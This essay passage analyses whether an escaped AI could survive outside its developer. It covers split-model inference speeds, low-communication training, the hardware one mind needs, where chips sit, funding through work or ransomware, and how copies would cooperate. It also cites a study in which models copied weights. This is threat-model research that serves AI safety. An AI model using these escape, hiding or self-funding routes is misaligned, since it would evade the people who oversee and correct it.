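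Splitting a model across computers no longer takes much expertise. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes standalone software that pools the graphics cards in several computers and decides whether to run a model on one computer or split it among several. A worm's author would still have to make this work secretly and without the owners' consent.

### Measured speeds over the internet

The best-known system for running split models over the internet is Petals, which volunteers have used since 2022. *Petals* (2022) describes how a user's computer first finds a chain of servers that together hold all of a model's layers. Each server keeps its intermediate results for the conversation, so only the newest token's activations have to travel between machines. The 2022 system ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. The project's website, BigScience's *Petals*, later reported speeds of up to 6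 tokens per second for Llama 2 70B and up to 4 for Falcon, which has 180 billion weights.

The worked example also uses Llama 2 70B, so the two speeds should be comparable. At six tokens per second, each token takes about 167 milliseconds, which is enough for only three 50-millisecond hops. The chain that reached this speed must have had fewer machines than the example or shorter delays between them.

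Petals can also recover when a server drops out. In Borzunov and colleagues' design, the user's computer keeps a record of everything it has sent to each server. If a server disappears, the user's computer finds another that holds the same layers and sends it the record, which the new server uses to rebuild the lost results. This takes little time early in a conversation, but after 100,000 tokens the record in the worked example is 1.6 gigabytes, and sending it over a 30-megabit-per-second link stops all work for 7 minutes.

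Later systems mostly try to use fewer hops. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, tested on volunteers' graphics cards, that builds each chain from as few machines as possible and keeps it within one region. The system uses the remaining machines to build additional complete copies of the model, which raise total output without lengthening any chain. It cut delays by a factor of 1.66 on average, and 3.2 at best, compared with earlier decentralized systems. The models tested had at most tens of billions of weights.

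Chen and colleagues measured where the time goes when a 30-billion-weight model runs on three gaming cards in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 conversations at once. Each transfer between cards took 58 milliseconds and communication took up 57% of the time, compared with 10 milliseconds and 18% in a data centre. They then built their own system, BloomBee, and tested it with cards in California, New Jersey and Canada. It produced 108 tokens per second in total, compared with 89 for Petals on the same machines, but only 3.4 per second for each of the 32 conversations.

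BloomBee produced 117 tokens per second on 45-gigabit links and 67 on 20-megabit links, so it kept more than half its output with less than a two-thousandth of the bandwidth. Chen and colleagues slowed down the links in one cluster for this test, so the test probably left out most of the delay that real distance adds. They also moved some of the model's working data from the graphics cards to ordinary memory, which let the model fit on two cards instead of three. On the 20-megabit links, the two cards produced 22% more than the three had. The dilution argument's third premise holds in this case, since adding the third machine made a real neural network run slower. But BloomBee's planning software can detect such a case in advance and leave the machine out.

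These systems show that a model with tens of billions of weights, split across a short chain of computers, can hold a conversation at about reading speed. They don't show how well a model with trillions of weights would run over the internet. Chen and colleagues intend their system for work that isn't urgent, such as processing large sets of documents.

### Why training tolerates slow links

Training copes with slow links better than inference does, even though it takes much more computing. One reason is that the text already exists, so a model in training can process a whole passage at once and check its predictions against the words that come next. Borzunov and colleagues point out that the number of exchanges between computers therefore doesn't grow with the length of the passage, whereas a split model needs a new round of exchanges for every token it writes.

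The more important reason is that training can run on complete copies of the model. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the real text and calculates a gradient, the list of adjustments to the weights that would improve the predictions. In ordinary large-scale training, many nodes hold the same model, and each calculates a gradient from different text. They average their gradients and all apply the result, so they start the next step with identical weights.

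Training a large model over home connections would be hopelessly slow if the computers had to exchange gradients at every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, as an example. At 60 megabits per second, exchanging the gradients once takes about eight days. Training took about 235,000 steps, so the whole run would take around 5,000 years.

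The nodes can save nearly all of this time by communicating less often. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method from Google DeepMind, each node starts with the same weights and trains alone for a set number of steps. The nodes then average the changes in their weights, use the result to update the shared model, and start again from there. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained this way on eight nodes performed as well as one whose nodes synchronized at every step, with 500 times less communication.

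Nodes can also compress what they send. In the training of Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, each node sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes and rounded each to one of four values. This reduced the data by a factor of more than 146. The node kept a record of what it had left out and added this to later updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took 70 seconds to synchronize, so they spent 94.5% of their time training.

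The reported link speeds don't quite fit these figures. Each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and each of the 20 nodes has to download 19 of them, which would take about ten minutes at the stated 500 megabits per second. Lidin and colleagues may have meant megabytes, which are eight times larger. Even with ten-minute pauses, the nodes would spend two-thirds of their time training.

Rahman (2026) simulated this kind of training in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, using links with 100 megabits per second of bandwidth and a 100-millisecond delay. The delay had no significant effect, because each synchronization took thousands of times longer than a signal's round trip.

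All this applies to a model that fits on each node. Training needs much more memory than inference because a node has to store the gradient and a running record of past adjustments as well as the weights. Together these usually take about 16 bytes per weight, or over a terabyte for Covenant-72B. Each participant therefore had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Anyone could join the run without permission, but few people own such hardware.

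### Pooling what copies learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, considers this kind of sharing a basic advantage of digital minds over biological ones. Thousands of identical copies can each study different data and then share what they have learned very efficiently. People can't average the connections in their brains, because no two brains are wired alike. Hinton thinks this sharing is why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

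DiLoCo does what Hinton describes, and it works because the copies are nearly the same. If the copies train alone for too long, they may find different solutions that don't combine well. In Rahman's example, two copies descend parallel valleys in a landscape where lower ground means smaller errors, and averaging their changes may put the model on the hill between them. Training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one node to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a single cluster to train an equally good model. Large models seem to lose less efficiency than small ones.

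Running a model doesn't change its weights, so the model doesn't learn as it does in training. If one copy of an escaped AI discovers how to get past a particular firewall, the discovery exists only in the text it has written and the activations it has stored. The copy can send the others a note. To build the discovery into every copy's weights, the AI has to run further training, which needs extra memory, and distribute the changes.

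Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, is especially easy to spread across machines. Most of the work is in making the attempts, which each node can do on its own before sending back the text. The nodes can even use weights a few updates old. Epoch AI describes a 2025 run called INTELLECT-2, which coordinated more than 800 nodes to train a 32-billion-weight model this way. An AI that had captured many machines could train on them similarly, provided each machine or small group of machines could hold a complete copy of the model.

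### Training a split model

Two projects in 2026 trained models that no single node held in full. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the 40-day training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, on 330 nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections. The system divided the model into seven stages, copied each stage to many nodes, and sent every batch of text through one node per stage. It avoided failed nodes and gave more work to fast ones.

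Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Conventional training software would have stopped at each departure. Such interruptions are a serious problem even in data centres. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Agora kept training at 63% of the efficiency of a comparable data-centre run and produced a final model that was almost as good.

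To manage this, Avraham and colleagues had to shrink the activations about a hundredfold. They designed the model from the start so that the activations passed between stages stayed within a small set of patterns. An AI trying to split itself might not be able to shrink its activations this way without retraining its existing weights.

Orion-100B is a larger model, with 100 billion weights in 16 stages. Cruz trained it on 48 separate graphics cards in five American data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of cards in one place. But the run lasted only two days and covered 1.1 billion tokens, far too little to produce a useful model. At its rate of 9,000 tokens per second, training on the 1.1 trillion tokens used for Covenant-72B would take nearly four years.

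Neither result means that a split model can generate text quickly over the internet. A training run can hide network delays, much as batching does, because each node works on one batch while another crosses a link. Pluralis-8B processed 170,000 tokens per second in training, but the finished model, run on the same seven stages with 50-millisecond links, would generate at most three tokens per second.

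### How far internet training has come

The standard estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. By this measure, Covenant-72B is still the largest of the best-known training runs over the internet.

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | What each participant held | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Full model | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Full model | 2.9 × 10^23 |
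| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Full model | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | One of 7 stages | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | One of 16 stages | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 70B, a data-centre model from 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% in the same comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about 140 times as many as Covenant-72B, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about a thousand times as many as the largest training runs over the internet up to the end of 2025.

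Companies at the frontier spread their training too, but over much better links. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that Google and OpenAI have already trained models across several data centres. As Epoch AI has argued, a company that can't get enough electricity in one place could build several large sites near different power plants and run them as a single cluster. An AI that stayed inside such a company could use that network.

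Epoch AI expects training over the public internet to keep growing but not to catch up with frontier training this decade. From 2020 to 2025, the computing used in the largest such runs grew about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can supply that much hardware. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second, or about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A network as valuable as Bitcoin's, with some $30 billion of equipment, could reach 3 × 10^27. These comparisons suggest that the networks could still grow 30- to 3,000-fold. So far, none of the 2026 runs in the table exceeds the range Epoch AI had recorded by the end of 2025, so growth this year seems to have fallen well short of 20-fold.

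Rahman's simulation concerns a rich developer hiding from regulators, whose situation is closer to an escaped AI's. The developer buys hardware, divides it into nodes no more powerful than 16 H100 chips, and connects them with 100-megabit links. In two years, 101 such nodes could match the computing that went into GPT-4, at a hardware cost of $91 million. Matching GPT-5's would take 2,880 nodes and $2.3 billion.

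The benefit of each added node shrinks quickly in Rahman's results, though it never turns negative. Going from 7 nodes to 101 multiplies the hardware by 14 but the useful computing by only about 6, because the copies drift apart between synchronizations. Model quality improves even less. No node can hold a model of more than 160 billion weights, so most of the larger network's extra computing goes to overtraining a model that is too small. After an adjustment for this, 101 nodes achieve only 2.4 times as much as 7 do.

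An AI limited to captured laptops would be worse off than Rahman's developer. A million laptops, each doing a trillion operations per second, could in principle do 8.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, or about 40% of the number used to train GPT-4. But a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can train a model of only about a billion weights. To train a larger model, the AI would have to split it among the laptops, as Agora does, but with a million machines instead of 330.

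## Running complete copies, and the hardware each copy needs

The main reply to the dilution argument is that an AI running complete copies of itself avoids nearly all the delays that slow a model split across computers.

The copies still need the network to exchange messages, but the messages use very little bandwidth. In the Llama 2 70B example, each machine in the chain passed on 16 kilobytes of activations for every token. A complete copy can send its conclusions to another as text, which takes about four bytes per token, or 1/4,000 as much data. A home connection that uploads 30 megabits per second could carry the output of 9,000 copies, each writing 100 tokens per second. Network delay hardly matters either. A copy writing at that speed takes five seconds to produce a 500-token message, and sending it halfway round the world adds a tenth of a second. In the ten-machine chain, network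 delay would add more than four minutes to producing the same message.

Sending a copy to a new machine can take hours or days. A file of one terabyte, which holds a trillion weights at one byte each, takes 2.2 hours to send at 1 gigabit per second and about three days at 30 megabits per second. In a May 2026 study by Palisade Research, which used deliberately vulnerable test machines, Alibaba's Qwen models copied themselves in 6% to 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, but they copied Qwen's in 81% and 33% of attempts, respectively.

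The reply works only if one mind fits on hardware the AI can get. Estimates of the hardware needed range from a single gaming card to 20 megawatts of computers, about 35,000 times the power such a card draws.

### The case for a single gaming card

The lowest estimate comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that a human-level AI running at human speed will need "something like one consumer gaming GPU". His guess covers both training and running the system, and he expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that companies were using for language models in 2022.

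Byrnes argues that the human brain already runs a much better learning algorithm than those in current AI, though nobody yet understands it. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. The instructions for growing a brain fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Much of the brain is cortex, which he describes as 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. He thinks that once somebody understands how the brain learns, reaching superintelligence will take very little extra research, because a digital version can have more neurons, run faster and copy itself.

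The brain proves that 1.4 kilograms of matter using 20 watts can support human intelligence, but not that a gaming card can. For that, Byrnes relies on two of his earlier estimates. He put the brain's computing at no more than 10^14 operations per second, because its synapses (the connections between neurons) pass on roughly that many signals. This is a hundredth of the figure in the 2014 LessWrong thread, and about what an RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, can do. He also argued that although the brain has about 100 trillion synapses, everything it has learned comes to at most 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would easily fit in the card's memory.

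The memory estimate is the less certain of the two. In another LessWrong discussion, an engineer who works on AI chips assumed that each of 68 billion neurons has about 1,000 connections and that each connection takes one byte. The total is 68 terabytes, over 5,000 times Byrnes's figure. The engineer calculated that such a brain would need 960 of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost perhaps $50 million to build. If every connection were stored separately, a gaming card would also read its memory too slowly. With 100 trillion synapses each firing once a second, the card would have to read up to 100 terabytes per second, but it can read only about one.

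The two estimates differ so much because the engineer was working out what it takes to imitate a brain connection by connection, while Byrnes was working out what it takes to do the same job with a program written for a computer. Language models give Byrnes's estimate some support, since a 27-gigabyte network with 27 billion weights holds more facts than any person knows. But storing facts compactly is probably easier than storing the ability to run a company, and nobody has built the kind of system Byrnes has in mind.

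Byrnes is sure that a superintelligence won't be a language model. He argues that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which limits them to what humans already know. This argument looks much less convincing now than it did in June 2025. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists results that AI systems reached before any human did, including a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can blow up in finite time. Byrnes could answer that his test was different, since he asked for an AI that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help.

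If Byrnes is wrong about language models, the first superintelligence may well be a very large language model that needs far more hardware than a gaming card. If he is right, the dangerous kind of AI hasn't been invented yet, and in 2025 he thought inventing it would probably take another 5 to 25 years. Either way, his hardware estimate is little help in predicting what an AI that escaped this year would need.

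### The case for 20 megawatts

The engineer who argued in 2023 that home connections were too slow for GPT-4 also argued that a superintelligence would need too much power to survive on stolen computers and stolen money. The engineer started from an estimate by George Hotz, a programmer who runs an AI hardware company, that brains are about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as computers. A brain uses 20 watts, so by that estimate a human-level AI would use 20 kilowatts. The engineer assumed that a superintelligence would need at least 1,000 times as much computing as a human-level AI, which would take at least 20 megawatts.

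The last multiplication depends on performance growing logarithmically with computing power. The engineer said that small improvements on most benchmarks take large multiples of computing power, and that anyone who thought otherwise should produce a paper showing it.

A later paper mostly confirms this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They fitted this formula:

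C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate k, the gain in C for each unit increase in ln(F), at 0.168. Multiplying F by 1,000 therefore adds 0.168 × ln(1,000), or about 1.2 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the same scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a thousand times as much training computation raises capability by slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

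But that is the computing needed to train a model, and the engineer's 20 megawatts were for running one. The computing needed to run a model grows more slowly. Developers usually enlarge a model and its training text together, so with 1,000 times the computing they train a model about 32 times as large on about 32 times as much text. Running the larger model takes about 32 times as much computing per token, so on this reasoning the engineer's superintelligence would need about 640 kilowatts.

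Better algorithms can also replace hardware. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better algorithms add about 0.3 points a year even if the amount of computing used for training stays the same. Four years of such progress would add as much as a thousandfold increase in computing.

The engineer could reply that a superintelligence might also have to think for much longer about each problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, provides evidence for this. It compares models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, which suggests that the underlying networks are similar. Yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a capability index.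 Both o1 and o3 had more training after pretraining, and they write out much more reasoning, so each answer takes more computation.

However, thinking for longer doesn't take more memory for the weights. A copy that needs ten times as many tokens to solve a problem uses the same machine for ten times as long. If returns to thinking time are logarithmic, an AI could still run on modest hardware, but it would be slow at hard problems.

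### What large models need in 2026

Models whose weights anyone can download give a firmer idea of the hardware needed. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 with a trillion weights, which take up about a terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, so it can hold the whole model. Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts, or somewhat more with cooling, so the 20-kilowatt guess from 2023 was close to what a large model now needs.

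With batching, though, a single server can run dozens of instances of the same mind, and each of them needs well under a kilowatt.

Kimi K2 can even run without AI chips. It uses only 32 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs fairly little arithmetic, and memory is the main obstacle. An ordinary server with over a terabyte of standard memory might read 500 gigabytes per second, which allows at most about 15 tokens per second. That is slow for a data centre, but it is ten times as fast as the chain of ten gaming cards in the earlier example, even though the model is 14 times as large.

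The best closed models are probably larger. Developers rarely publish their sizes, but Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is less than outsiders had assumed, and it limits how big the models can be. In a discussion of the disclosure on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov lowered an estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series from 650 billion to 450 billion weights used per token. The new figure assumes that Anthropic trained on 60 tokens for each of those weights. At six operations per weight per token, training would take 6 × 60 × (450 billion)², or about 7 × 10^25 operations, which is below 10^26.

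Nesov also assumes that the whole model is about eight times the size of the part in use. The full model would then have 3.6 trillion weights and take up 3.6 terabytes, which would require three of the eight-chip servers. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations, so they are probably bigger. Three servers in one room still count as a single node, and thousands of companies and universities have comparable hardware.

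Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that could run on one RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

To train a new model with 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed. backslashN worried that even this many chips are few enough to escape the monitoring that proposed international agreements depend on. An escaped AI with a few servers could run on them at full speed, but it couldn't train a successor its own size in any reasonable time.

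### How quickly the requirement is falling

A mind of a given ability will need less computing next year than it does today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the computing needed to train a model to a fixed level has fallen by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6, though their estimates from three generations of Llama models range from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Kaplan doesn't give a yearly rate but writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability.

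Genewein and colleagues use a conservative estimate that the computing needed to run models falls threefold a year. The hardware for the same amount of computing also gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Together these cut the cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years.

At that rate, costs fall a thousandfold in five years. The engineer had estimated that a thousandfold gain in power efficiency would take 20 years from better chips alone. Another participant in the 2023 exchange also counted progress in algorithms and expected a thousandfold gain in about ten years. That person thought an AI only slightly smarter than a human could then steal enough money to rent the computing it needed, and hide well enough to keep it. Trends since 2023 have been faster than even this forecast assumed.

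Today's largest open models take up about a terabyte. Fitting their abilities into a gaming card's 32 gigabytes means shrinking them about 30-fold, which would take about three years at a threefold improvement a year. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman expects it sooner, predicting that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the leading open models of 2026, and calls this conservative. Epoch AI's measured lag of 6 to 12 months makes the prediction plausible, at least on benchmarks.

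Some past gains from better algorithms may be smaller on small hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10^15 operations and 28 in runs of 10^17. Extrapolating to the size of run for which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a factor of about 91. An AI trying to train new models on a few captured machines might therefore benefit much less from new algorithms than a large company does. This doesn't affect an AI that only runs models that are already trained.

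An escaped AI's own weights don't shrink as the field improves. It can store each weight less precisely, in half a byte instead of one, usually with a small loss of quality. To get much smaller than that, it has to train a new model to imitate it, and the new model would be a different mind that might not share its goals.

Models that run on small hardware also always lag behind the newest ones in ability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best downloadable models of 2026 have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, and those that fit on one card are further behind. Whether this lag protects anyone depends on what the AI is trying to do. A model that can break into a neglected server today will still be able to do so in two years if nobody has fixed the server, but it will do much worse against a bank whose defences run on the newest models. Genewein and colleagues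 make a similar exception to their forecast of cheap AI, noting that contests such as cyber-defence may always require the largest models.

### Where the chips are

The world has plenty of hardware that could run complete copies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were already running. OpenAI's data centres had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and 1.9 gigawatts of power, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, the engineer's 20 kilowatts would power about 18 H100s, which together do roughly as much arithmetic as one server with eight B200s.

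That makes the estimates directly comparable. The rents below assume Cruz's price of $50 an hour for an eight-B200 server, and the same price for equal computing power elsewhere.

| Estimate | H100s per mind | Minds the 20 million could run | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, human-level AI on one gaming card | 0.1 | 200 million | $0.30 |
| The engineer, human-level AI at 20 kilowatts | 18 | 1.1 million | $50 |
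| Nesov's size for Claude Opus 4, on three servers | 54 | 370,000 | $150 |
| The engineer, superintelligence at 20 megawatts | 18,000 | 1,100 | $50,000 |

(The third row counts sets of weights, and each set could serve dozens of instances.)

Even on the engineer's estimate of the hardware a superintelligence needs, there is room for about a thousand of them. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic has agreed to rent from xAI, has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s and could run 16 without splitting any between sites. The first premise of the dilution argument is that a highly capable mind needs more than any one obtainable machine. On this estimate, that is true only if the AI can't get into a large data centre. On the other three estimates, it is false for anyone who can obtain a few good servers.

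It is much less certain how many of these chips an escaped AI could reach. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, recommendation systems, image generators, scientific work and other uses. But this breakdown is by user, and many of the other users rent their chips from Google, Amazon or Microsoft, in buildings much like the ones where the leading models run. A cloud company can see how busy each of its machines is and can shut any of them off.

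Very large sites hold only part of the world's AI computing power. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the equivalent of 500,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and xAI's two Memphis sites had 550,000 between them. Together, the three sites have about 5% of all the AI chips sold. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The world's total has grown about as fast, tripling in 2025, so the largest sites don't seem to be gaining a larger share.

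Epoch AI counts chips in data centres but not in home computers. As a very rough guess, there might be 100 million gaming computers whose cards average 30 trillion operations per second. Together they would equal about 3 million H100s, or a seventh of the data-centre total. Few of the cards have more than 16 gigabytes of memory, and none could hold a leading model whole. But if Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, many of them could hold a human-level mind and run it at perhaps a third of human speed. Ordinary homes would then be the largest hiding place for copies, though on the other estimates home computers are nearly useless for running them.

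A hundred complete copies of a trillion-weight model would take up less than 0.01% of the world's AI chips. That is too small a share to notice in global statistics, but the owners of the hundred expensive servers involved would probably notice. Byrnes describes unsecured chips that nobody has yet hacked or bid for as a form of "free energy" for an AI, and argues that the first AI to steal some will become better at stealing more. Rising demand uses up part of this supply. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in 2026 because the leading developers want so many. Higher prices give owners less reason to leave chips idle.

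### Whether a copy could pay its own way

An AI that can't steal hardware might rent it. In the 2023 exchange, someone replied to the engineer that the electricity for a 20-kilowatt mind would cost about 6 euros an hour in Germany, less than a human worker, but left out the cost of the chips. Renting the server costs $50 an hour, or $440,000 a year, which is about eight times the cost of the electricity. That is still no more than a good programmer costs at a large American company, and the server can do several dozen jobs at once.

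In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, one participant doubted that AIs would soon maintain themselves across the internet, for what they called mundane economic reasons. Running Moonshot's Kimi K3 on one's own hardware was so difficult and expensive, they wrote, that anyone who managed it could become briefly famous online. A rogue AI would have to pay for hosting without the savings that large companies get from serving millions of customers, and its customers could hire the same model, or a better one, from somebody else.

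Another participant replied that it was unwise to bet on this holding for future models, which will be much cheaper to run. The first answered that cheaper models wouldn't help, because an AI's success depends on how it compares with its competitors. They argued that someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have become a millionaire, but a business built on GPT-3 today would lose to rivals with the same idea and a newer model.

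Recent prices support this argument. Genewein and colleagues report that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023, faster than their conservative estimate of the fall in underlying costs. If a copy running on one server earns $500 an hour this year, other companies may be selling the same work for $40 to $100 next year. The server's rent won't fall nearly as fast, and rents rose in 2026. A rogue AI that supports itself through honest work would have to keep improving to stay in business, and it can't train a better version of itself on a few rented servers.

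The argument is weaker for dishonest work. Ransomware victims paid criminals more than a billion dollars in 2023, enough to rent about 2,300 eight-chip servers for a year, or two of the engineer's 20-megawatt superintelligences. An AI would need far less to survive, since one server costs $440,000 a year. But as the sceptic pointed out, it would have rivals here too, because criminals can also use leading models, by tricking them or with a friendly government's help.

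The engineer also expected people to pursue an escaped superintelligence with AIs that were less efficient but easier to control, and thought the pursuers would win because they could afford much more computing. An AI with 2,300 stolen or rented servers would have the equivalent of about 41,000 H100s, while OpenAI alone had 40 times as many at the end of 2025. But the pursuers would first have to find the AI, and a server running a stolen model looks much like any other customer's server.

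## What many copies achieve by working together

A thousand copies of an AI running on captured or rented servers could do a thousand times as much thinking per hour as one copy. This might make the group more intelligent than any single copy, or it might only let the AI do more work at the same level of ability.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it improves when it gains members or organizes them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things other animals can't. Bostrom thinks that each form is best at different tasks, but that any of them could eventually produce the others. For example, a thousand copies of a good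 AI researcher might design an AI cleverer than any of them, though they would need far more hardware to train it.

A thousand copies of one mind form a collective. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists three disadvantages of a collective compared with a single fast mind. Its work has to be divisible into parts that members can do at the same time, and they have to spend effort communicating. It also can't finish any one piece of work as quickly, because an answer takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps. Grace infers that a mind running a thousand times as fast could do anything a thousand copies could, at least as well. But capturing more servers doesn't make a mind run a thousand times as fast, so an escaped AI would mostly have to work as a collective.

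Grace also points out that organizations react slowly compared with the people in them. If someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can try to stop the thief at once, but the company contributes only what it arranged beforehand, such as having an employee there. Similarly, if an administrator did something unexpected on one of a thousand servers, each running a copy, the copy on that server would react as fast as any single copy, and the other 999 would help only if they had prepared for the situation.

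### When many searchers match one fast mind

Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people working at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one would, and how much sooner depends on how much their times vary.

That variation can matter a lot. If finding the fact takes exactly 100 steps of a minute each, ten copies need 100 minutes, just as one does. If each copy takes between 50 and 150 minutes, with every time in between equally likely, the quickest of ten finishes in about 59 minutes on average. And if each copy has a fresh 1% chance of success every minute, one copy needs 100 minutes on average and ten copies need about 10.5, so the ten almost match a mind that runs ten times as fast.

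Many copies can also solve problems that a single copy usually can't. If one attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. To an outsider, this could look like greater intelligence. But more attempts don't help if a single copy has no chance of success. The AI must also be able to recognize the right answer among hundreds of wrong ones, and identical copies may all make the same mistake, in which case their attempts aren't independent.

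A reader who commented on *Superintelligence 5* doubted that greater numbers produce higher quality, even among humans. There may be 1,000 or 10,000 times as many trained composers now as in the eighteenth century, the reader wrote, but there aren't 1,000 Mozarts. Using lists of important discoveries, the reader calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose about as much, so their total output of advances hardly changed. The reader blamed poor organization, since scientists can't keep up with most of one another's work.

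Another commenter, who had published experiments on graphene, thought that discoveries had become harder. The early graphene experiments were fairly simple, while later ones needed stacks of perfectly clean layers that were "insanely hard" to make. The commenter also doubted that the world could keep up today's rate of progress with only as many scientists as it had in the 1700s. The argument is hard to settle from history, because nobody can make the scientists of 2000 start from the science of 1800. Researchers can run a better test by giving the same problem to one AI agent and to a team of them. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as web search.

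### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. The agents in a team had to share that budget.

The teams used four structures. In independent teams, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. Centralized teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, every agent debated every other agent. Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also let agents talk directly to each other.

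| Task | Single agent's success rate | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line jobs | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so the best financial teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, and the worst Minecraft teams lowered it from 57% to 17%. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents across all tasks and team structures, which is no real difference.

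Kim and colleagues read records of the agents' work to find out why the results varied so much. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. But in the financial tasks, one agent could study news about a merger while others read company filings or worked out the effect on operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another, and its research stayed shallow.

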